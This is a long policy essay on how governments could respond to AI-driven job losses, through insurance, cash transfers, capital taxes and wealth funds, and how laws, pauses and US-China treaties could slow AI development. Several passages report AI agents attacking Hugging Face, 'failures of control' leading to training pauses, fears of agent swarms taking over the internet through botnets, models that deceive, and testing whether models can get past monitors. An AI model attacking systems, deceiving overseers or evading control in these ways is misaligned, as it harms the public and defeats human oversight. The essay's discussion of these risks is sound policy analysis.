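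Inequality could grow without mass unemployment. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that the share of income going to owners of capital may rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), more productive AI moves workers between types of work and changes what each type pays.

The losses could also come suddenly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession, when tax revenue is already falling. The economist Anton Korinek recommends responding with taxes and public spending. He considers interest rates a blunt instrument. A rate cut would affect the whole economy, not just the industries losing jobs.

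### What people at the AI companies propose

Some of the most detailed plans come from companies that would profit from the disruption. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital, trials of a 32-hour week and a safety net that expands automatically. OpenAI admits that the gains may "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports. But it does not specify who would finance the fund. If the fund bought AI shares, it would also help raise their price.

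In *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, economists at Google DeepMind, assess eleven policies by how well each protects people's welfare, how far it preserves their agency and democratic power, how it holds up in different economic futures, and how feasible it is. These aims can conflict. A monthly payment can protect a household's income within weeks but leaves the household dependent on each year's government budget, while a stake in a fund gives people more independence but takes much longer to build.

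Their essay was published by the DeepMind Institute, a platform whose essays are not Google's official view, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Google still has an interest in the subject, because it would pay some of the taxes under discussion and would benefit if governments dealt with job losses through welfare policy instead of restricting AI.

A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 measures and recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax. The comparison relied on an evaluation by multiple software agents, which is weaker evidence than a trial with real people.

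*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that redistribution volunteered by AI companies cannot work, because the people affected usually have to extract a social contract from the powerful. That is a good reason not to depend on the companies' goodwill. But an AI company's support doesn't make a policy bad, and most of these policies existed long before OpenAI.

### Insurance for lost jobs and lower pay

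Unemployment insurance pays people part of their old wage while they look for work, for up to 26 weeks in most US states. Federal law adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. OpenAI wants more safety nets with automatic triggers like this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Benefits could then expand without a new vote in Congress and shrink as conditions improved.

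The covid pandemic showed how much unemployment benefits depend on the systems that pay them. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to benefits because many states' old computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. As a result, about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated fraud in the pandemic programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion. Better computers and identity checks would have cost far less.

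Even a well-run system would not cover graduates who cannot find a first job, because people qualify through past work. Many Americans also lose their health insurance when they lose their job. OpenAI proposes benefit accounts that stay with the person. *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (Nicastro, 2026) supports this idea but rejects much of the rest of OpenAI's plan.

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. A US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000 would have received $4,000 a year. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared otherwise similar workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned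 more in total, and the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits.

In a Canadian trial in the 1990s, by contrast, wage insurance that covered 75% of the loss in earnings had little effect on how quickly people found work. Wage insurance also pays nothing to someone who can't find a new job, and two years of payments won't make up for a permanent fall in pay. It suits a moderate disruption, in which AI pushes people into worse jobs but plenty of jobs remain.

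### Retraining

Government retraining has a poor record. In a large randomised trial of US federal job programmes, access to funding for training did not raise employment or earnings over the first 30 months. Training took up people's time, and many could already find similar courses elsewhere.

Programmes that work closely with employers have done better. Year Up, a US non-profit, gives people aged 18 to 24 about six months of classes, followed by an internship of similar length. In a randomised trial, it raised their earnings by roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year and cost about $28,000 a person. Training a million people at that price would cost about $28 billion and require a million suitable vacancies.

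Year Up chooses its students carefully, so the results might be worse for a 50-year-old who never wanted to change career. It also prepares many of them for junior jobs in computing and finance, which are among those most exposed to AI. That is another reason to choose courses shortly before they start, based on the vacancies employers have at the time.

### Shorter working weeks

If AI reduces the amount of work, employers could share what remains among their staff instead of dismissing some of them. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at full pay raises the cost of each hour by 25%, so the employer breaks even only if output per hour also rises by 25%. AI may make that possible in some offices, but a nurse who has to be on a ward can't fit 40 hours of care into 32.

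In 2022, 61 British organisations with about 2,900 workers tried a shorter week at full pay for six months, and 56 kept it afterwards. The organisations had volunteered and the trial had no comparison group, so it shows only that a shorter week can work for employers who want one. France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000, and later studies found little or no lasting gain in employment.

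Germany's short-time work scheme is more useful in an emergency. An employer cuts hours, and the state replaces 60% of the net pay that staff lose, or 67% for parents. About six million workers were on the scheme at its peak in spring 2020. It preserves jobs well when demand will soon return, but if AI has permanently replaced the work, it only delays job losses.

### Cash payments

Cash reaches people whether or not they have worked before or can find a new job. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest recent US trial. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the second, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. With the payments included, their income was still about $9,900 a year higher.

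A small trial can't show what would happen to prices, wages or taxes if everyone received the money. Paying $1,000 a month to all 265 million US adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 65% of federal revenue in 2024.

A negative income tax costs less because the payment shrinks as income rises:

payment = guarantee − (withdrawal rate × income)

Under a negative income tax with a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone with no income receives $12,000 a year, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 on top of their earnings, and payments stop once earnings reach $24,000. Spending rises automatically if AI reduces people's earnings and stays lower if it doesn't, which makes the policy attractive when the future is uncertain. In US trials between 1968 and 1982, husbands worked about two weeks less a year and wives about three. Governments may worry less about that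 effect if AI has made jobs scarce.

A negative income tax is difficult to run because the government has to measure income quickly enough. A payment based on last year's tax return would miss someone who lost a job last month. Britain's Universal Credit solves this with monthly reports from employers, but the government announced it in 2010, planned to finish it in 2017 and was still moving people onto it in 2025. Flat payments are much faster. In 2020 the US government began sending relief money about two weeks after the law passed, using bank details it already had. A government that isn't ready to run a negative income tax could send flat payments first and recover some of the money from richer households through later tax bills.

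### Moving taxes from labour to capital

OpenAI suggests higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest, on corporate income and perhaps on "sustained AI-driven returns" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Nicastro objects that such taxes would reduce research and investment in new companies. The evidence partly supports him. After the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017, economists estimated that investment rose by about 11%, while corporate tax revenue initially fell by around 40%. Reversing the cut would probably raise a lot of money and reduce investment somewhat.

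Governments can limit how much a tax on profits discourages investment by letting companies deduct the cost of new investment, so that the tax falls mainly on unusually high profits. Such a tax would raise little while AI companies were spending heavily on data centres, but much more later if those investments paid off.

A tax on automated labour is harder to design. If an AI agent drafts letters that a secretary used to write, an official would have to decide how much of a worker it had replaced, and then do the same for spreadsheets and payroll software. South Korea's 2017 measure, which newspapers called the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for automation equipment. Anthropic lists automation taxes among its ideas for a moderate disruption, but doesn't necessarily endorse them.

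A value-added tax (VAT) avoids this problem by taxing what people spend, whether the money comes from wages or profits. New Zealand took about two years to introduce one in the 1980s, but the United States has no national VAT. A VAT takes a larger share of income from poorer households, so a government that relied on it would have to return some of the money to them.

### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns shares and other assets and can pay the returns to citizens. Paying 265 million US adults $1,000 a year would take $265 billion. If the fund withdrew 4% of its value each year, it would need about $6.6 trillion, or $25,000 for each adult. Norway's fund, the world's largest, held about $2 trillion in 2025.

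If the US government put in $100 billion a year and the investments grew 5% a year after inflation, the fund would take about 30 years to reach that size. At $500 billion a year, roughly a tenth of federal revenue, it would take just over ten years. At that size, the dividend would still be less than $20 a week.

Alaska, which had oil money to draw on, created its Permanent Fund in 1976 and paid the first dividend in 1982, according to MPost's *AGI Is Here, And The Clock Is Ticking*. The fund is now worth more than $100,000 per resident, yet the 2025 dividend was only $1,000, because the state spends most of the annual withdrawal on public services. The dividend doesn't seem to reduce overall employment, though it may lead more people to work part-time.

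Gifts of shares would not make the US fund grow much faster. Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund" meant to solve problems that AI causes, according to Mint's *Safety net cue*. If a company worth $1 trillion gave 5% of its shares to a national fund, withdrawing 4% of the gift each year would pay each US adult about $7.50 annually.

Nicastro also doubts that governments can manage so much money, citing the $1.48 trillion in debt that state and local pension plans have built up. Those plans promised fixed pensions without setting enough aside, whereas a fund that pays out 4% of whatever it owns cannot build up that kind of debt. Politicians could still raid it or steer its investments towards favoured companies. A big advantage of the fund is that the public still owns the assets if AI falls short of expectations, although a fund concentrated in AI shares would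 have lost much of its value.

### Which measures to prepare first

The lead times below are approximate and assume that a government already has the political support it needs.

| Measure | Time to set up | If disruption is small | If most jobs disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic unemployment insurance | 1–3 years to repair payment systems, then weeks | Costs little after the repairs | Payments end before people find work |
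| Wage insurance | 1–2 years | Few people claim | Useless without a new job |
| Retraining | 1–2 years, longer on a large scale | Good courses still help | Too few jobs to train for |
| Shorter working weeks | Months for a trial | A permanent cut may reduce output | Shares out the remaining work |
| Negative income tax | Several years; weeks for flat payments | Reduces poverty at a substantial cost | Helps most people, but needs a great deal of revenue |
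| Taxes on capital | 1–2 years | Costs some investment | A main source of revenue |
| Public wealth fund | Decades for a $1,000 dividend | Keeps most of its value if diversified | Helps only if it is already large |

Payment systems should come first, because insurance and cash transfers both depend on them and these systems would be useful in any recession. Governments could also set larger payments or higher capital taxes to take effect automatically if employment or wages reach set levels. A wealth fund also needs to start early, but the United States would have to save far more than $100 billion a year for it to matter much in the 2030s.

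In July 2026 a group that included sixteen Nobel laureates called for governments to start building such policies, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Better trials would help governments choose among them. No existing trial took place while AI was displacing large numbers of workers, so a training course or wage subsidy that worked in a healthy job market might fail in a worse one. Amodei writes that Anthropic has promised $200 million for research trials and evaluations of public policies. Independent researchers should control the design of this work and publish every result, since the findings could affect how much tax Anthropic pays.

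### Countries without frontier AI companies

A country can lose wages to AI without gaining the profits. India's technology industry employs nearly six million people, many of whom write software or run computer systems for foreign clients. If those clients switch to AI agents from American companies, India loses export earnings, wages and income tax, while most of the profit goes to shareholders abroad. Rich countries face the same problem, and in one of the UK government's scenarios for 2030, AI profits flow overseas. The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks most countries without their own frontier models will by default bear the risks of AI and miss most of the benefits (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, 80,000 Hours, 2026).

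Many countries already charge VAT when consumers buy digital services from abroad, and they could apply it to AI subscriptions, but that wouldn't tax the foreign company's profits. Britain's digital services tax comes closer to doing so. It takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and raises about £800 million a year. The government would have to extend it to cover most AI services. The United States strongly opposes such taxes, and Canada dropped its own in June 2025 to keep trade talks going.

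Countries can also get a share of AI profits by investing in the companies that earn them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, so Norwegians gain when American technology companies do well, even though Norway has no frontier AI company. Pension funds elsewhere could buy similar shares within a few months, but countries with few savings can't buy enough to replace lost wages.

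Poorer countries would find it hard to pay for cash transfers on their own. Giving a billion Indian adults 1,000 rupees (about $12) a month would cost 12 trillion rupees a year, nearly a quarter of the central government's 2025–26 budget. India can already send money directly to hundreds of millions of bank accounts, so the obstacle is revenue. OpenAI accepts that the solutions "must ultimately be global", but its proposals mostly concern the United States. A US wealth fund that paid only US citizens would not help a programmer in Bengaluru who lost her job to an American AI model.

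## Which laws, public bodies and agreements could steer or slow the transition?

Most AI laws now in force make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but few let anyone stop a dangerous model. Stronger laws could take effect before 2030 if legislators work as fast as California's did, but not if they take as long as the European Union's did. A law could probably slow American companies by several months, but a delay of years would need China's cooperation and a reliable way to catch cheating. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on neither.

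### What existing laws require

| Place | When the rules apply | What they compel |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Developers document their models. For models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, they must also assess severe risks, protect the model and report serious incidents |
| EU, high-risk uses | December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Suppliers manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight |
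| California | January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| China | August 2023, with labelling rules since September 2025 | Public chatbots and similar services pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and label AI-made content |
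| UK | No frontier AI law | Nothing specific to frontier models |

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of these laws. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw the model from the European market. The duties for high-risk uses haven't begun. The first were due in August 2026, but the technical standards companies need weren't ready, and an amendment this year postponed the duties by 12 to 16 months.

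The Act mainly applies once a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a law like this could miss a similar incident. California covers part of the gap by requiring large developers to send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. California, New York and Illinois also require developers to report critical safety incidents.

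Companies can comply with such laws without changing much. Anthropic's policy framework, which Amodei set out in June, would add regular reports on a developer's overall risk and a published review by an independent evaluator. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports such reports but suspects a reluctant company could easily game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its own policy.

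China's rules let officials keep a chatbot off the market until it passes an assessment. But the assessment focuses on what the chatbot may say, including about politics, and the rules exempt research models that the public can't use. The rules could therefore delay a model's release without slowing its development. In its 2024 manifesto, the UK's governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. More than two years later, the UK's AI Security Institute still tests models only with the developers' agreement.

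### How long a law takes

The last column of the table shows when a law first proposed in January 2027 would start to apply if it took as long as each earlier law.

| Law | First proposal | Duties apply | Time taken | A law proposed in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | May 2027 |
| California | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | January 2028 |
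| New York | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | November 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 months | May 2031 |
| EU, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 months | September 2033 |

California's figure understates how long the process took, which was almost two years counting from a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The EU's figure partly overstates its delay, because legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, when the original proposal was already well over a year old.

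Even a law made quickly can fall behind AI models. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 45-fold in the 22 months New York needed for its law. A law that sets a fixed level of ability or computing power will soon cover the wrong models unless a regulator can change the level. The EU's AI Act allows its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to be changed in this way.

A US federal law could also remove existing protections. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked this autumn, would have overridden a good deal of state law. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei now wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply.

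### Voluntary rules in Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a signing ceremony because of doubts about a similar policy (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). A national security memorandum followed on 6 June. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), reads the order and the memorandum as a move away from the free hand the administration had given AI companies.

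The government kept the framework confidential, so outsiders had little way to judge it. On 9 September, the policy group ARI (2026) and its allies asked the White House to publish it.

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor, and has an independent board committee make sure faults are fixed. The accord is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

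The accord does not name a testing method or a common auditor, so two companies could pass very different tests and both claim to comply. Still, a company that has hired an auditor and set up a board committee could comply with a later law sooner. Companies can also leave the accord, and Amodei, who welcomed it, argues that a single company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

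### Inspectors, standards and technical staff

Hassabis has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, while a federal agency supervises it. FINRA's members fund it, so it can offer higher salaries than the civil service, and it can change its rules faster than Congress changes the law.

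FINRA's power comes from a law that stops most brokers from dealing with the public unless they join. Without such a law, any member could leave an AI version. Industry regulators also overlook wrongdoing. A review that FINRA ordered in 2009 found that the regulator had failed to act on repeated warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. FINRA has thousands of members, whereas a frontier AI body would depend on a handful of very rich companies, any of which could put pressure on it.

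In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) favors inspectors who would work inside AI companies with the kind of access employees have, like the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. They would check training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed. TheZvi says both companies have let evaluators in but withheld full access to protect their trade secrets.

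Access alone doesn't ensure that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator embedded in an AI company needs a regulator to report to, the right to send reports that the company hasn't edited, and pay that the company can't cut off.

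The regulator needs staff who can tell whether an evaluator's warning is serious. Governments can hire them faster than they can pass laws. In 2023 the UK set up the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, with an initial £100 million, and it was testing models within months. A team of 200 specialists at £200,000 each, including overheads, would cost £40 million a year. This is easy to justify because the team could advise on hacking, fraud and the government's own use of AI even if AI progress stalled.

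### Checks on a few firms or officials

Anyone with the power to stop a model could abuse that power. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could stop it. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to shut out competitors.

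The second danger, that regulation protects incumbents, is easier to limit. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up can ignore most of them. Rules restricting who may train a frontier model would be more likely to protect incumbents.

To address the first danger, a law could divide the power to halt a model. A technical body would report that a model had crossed a limit, a different official would decide whether to halt it, and a court could review the decision within days. The halt order would lapse after, say, 90 days unless the official renewed it and published the reasons. This would be slower than letting one person decide, so an emergency order might take effect at once and lapse within a week.

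A government could also misuse AI it controls. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. AI agents that obeyed one person would remove that check. Legislatures could require AI in the police and armed forces to refuse unlawful orders, keep records courts can inspect, and come from more than one supplier. Companies need similar safeguards, such as requiring several people to approve any change to a model's instructions, so that no executive can secretly make the model loyal to himself.

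### Amodei's "extra year or two"

In his September essay, Amodei argues that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

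He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models could neither act as agents nor deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to study. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes the risk would fall greatly if developers used a slowdown to spend "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reached critical abilities.

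His point about 2023 is convincing for alignment research. But the time would also have been useful for DNA screening and secure data centres, which didn't depend on better models. And no one can show that two years is enough now, because no one knows how long reliable training methods will take to develop.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei would do with the time gained by a slowdown. Developers would run their operations more carefully, align their models better, learn to interpret what happens inside them and test them for longer. Governments could use the time for measures that take years to prepare. If AGI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2029, a measure that takes four years and starts in January 2027 would be ready a year too late. A one-year slowdown would make it ready in time.

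A slowdown also needs an agreed condition for ending it. For example, it might end once outside evaluators have tried for three months to get a model past its monitors and failed. Without an agreed condition, a company under commercial pressure could announce that it had done enough.

In an open letter quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, employees of AI companies seek government support for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. This is a more modest request than a slowdown, and people who disagree about whether to slow down now could still agree to support it.

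### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and it announced a broader pause in September. Both pauses followed failures of control, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume.

Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. It postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will follow. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

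Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it would take eight or nine such delays to gain a year. Not all his rivals have slowed, and Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the September essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new abilities back from the public. In that case, the models would keep improving inside the companies, and outsiders would know less about them.

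An older scheme, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, would have a developer pause the relevant work if its model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers would be told and would pause similar work too. They would resume only after adding adequate precautions. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei accepts that, for this reason, some kinds of coordination would need government support.

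### A legal speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Risk assessment would cover internal training and use as well as public release. Under the last principle, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

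The speed limit is the most novel part. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, more capable model to improve later ones, and a regulator could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

The table shows how many rounds of improvement a developer could complete in a year if it started building each model only after the wait for the previous one had ended.

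| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The wait slows a developer little while each model takes months to build, but it matters more as the loop speeds up. A 90-day wait limits the loop to about four rounds a year. Anthropic's 14-day trial would allow up to 26, so it is useful mainly as practice.

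The effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait. They could also release many small updates, each too minor to count as a new model, or describe capabilities research as safety work. A regulator would need embedded evaluators to notice either practice.

Some critics think even this law would be too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". TheZvi complains that this doesn't answer the main question of whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it.

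### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the most ambitious proposal for a slowdown. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, stresses that it is recommending this course, not predicting it. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads it as a claim that AI governance has to become a treaty on computing power, because voluntary promises by companies won't be enough.

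In the scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. In its later essay, the AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might do better to regulate at home first. Inspectors could then learn their work in American data centres, and China would have more reason to believe that the United States would keep to a treaty.

### Checking that nobody cheats

A treaty would have to limit something that inspectors can observe. Chips are the obvious choice, because TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones and inspectors could record each as it left the factory. Chips already in use are harder to find, because the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, spread over many countries.

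If a government hid 100,000 of these chips, or 0.5% of that total, they would draw about 100 megawatts. That is a tenth of the capacity of one of today's largest AI data centres, so the site housing them might pass for an ordinary commercial one. Running at 40% of their full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could repeat the training run for Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, in under five months.

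Better algorithms would make such a site more dangerous every year. If efficiency tripled annually, then after two years the hidden chips could match the same model in 16 days, and after ten years the computing power needed would have fallen about 59,000-fold. A treaty that only counted chips would therefore fail long before 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A would slow research too, but research is much harder to inspect. A new training method can fit in a short document, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informers and the embedded evaluators.

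Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. From outside, a data centre that trains a model looks much like one that runs models for customers. The owner could give inspectors records of each job, or limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder large training runs more than it would hinder running models for customers. Either method would have to work without revealing model weights or military secrets, and engineers would need time to build and test it.

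The nuclear test ban of 1963 shows how much a treaty depends on verification. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A first AI treaty might similarly cover only very large data centres, which satellites can see.

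### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started with a much smaller step, agreeing in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese State Council calls them the AI Dialogue, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

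US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next US-China meeting, in Shenzhen later that month, to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nothing he described would commit either country to slow down.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before the United States and China could use an incident channel, both would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other and assign technical staff. The United States has no federal reporting law, so in July its government might have had little information to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may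 be close to the most that the current relationship allows.

### Objections to a slowdown

If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese companies might not. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a slowdown of a year or two would use it up if Chinese companies kept their pace. To protect the lead, he would block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad and prevent the theft of models. TheZvi thinks the effective lead is larger, because a country that can catch up by following may not be able to advance the frontier by itself. If he is right, slowing the leaders would also slow the followers. But the export controls make a treaty harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt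 to curb China's development.

A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of the world total. A year's delay would result in 10 million deaths that AI could have prevented. It would save more lives than that on average only if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.125 percentage points. People who think such a catastrophe is plausible will consider that a small reduction, while others will see the delay as a large and certain loss. A delay might also increase the danger if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

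If a law froze the size of training runs for two years while the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, developers would have almost seven times as much computing power when the freeze ended. They could then make much of the progress the freeze was meant to spread out in a single jump. A regulator could avoid this by raising the limit in small steps. A waiting period causes less of a problem because developers can keep training larger models.

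Government opposition is the most immediate obstacle to a federal speed limit. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), which gives Amodei's principles a better chance of becoming a bill. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans oppose him, the limit would have to wait until 2029. A bill proposed that January would have to move about as fast as New York's law to apply before the end of 2030.
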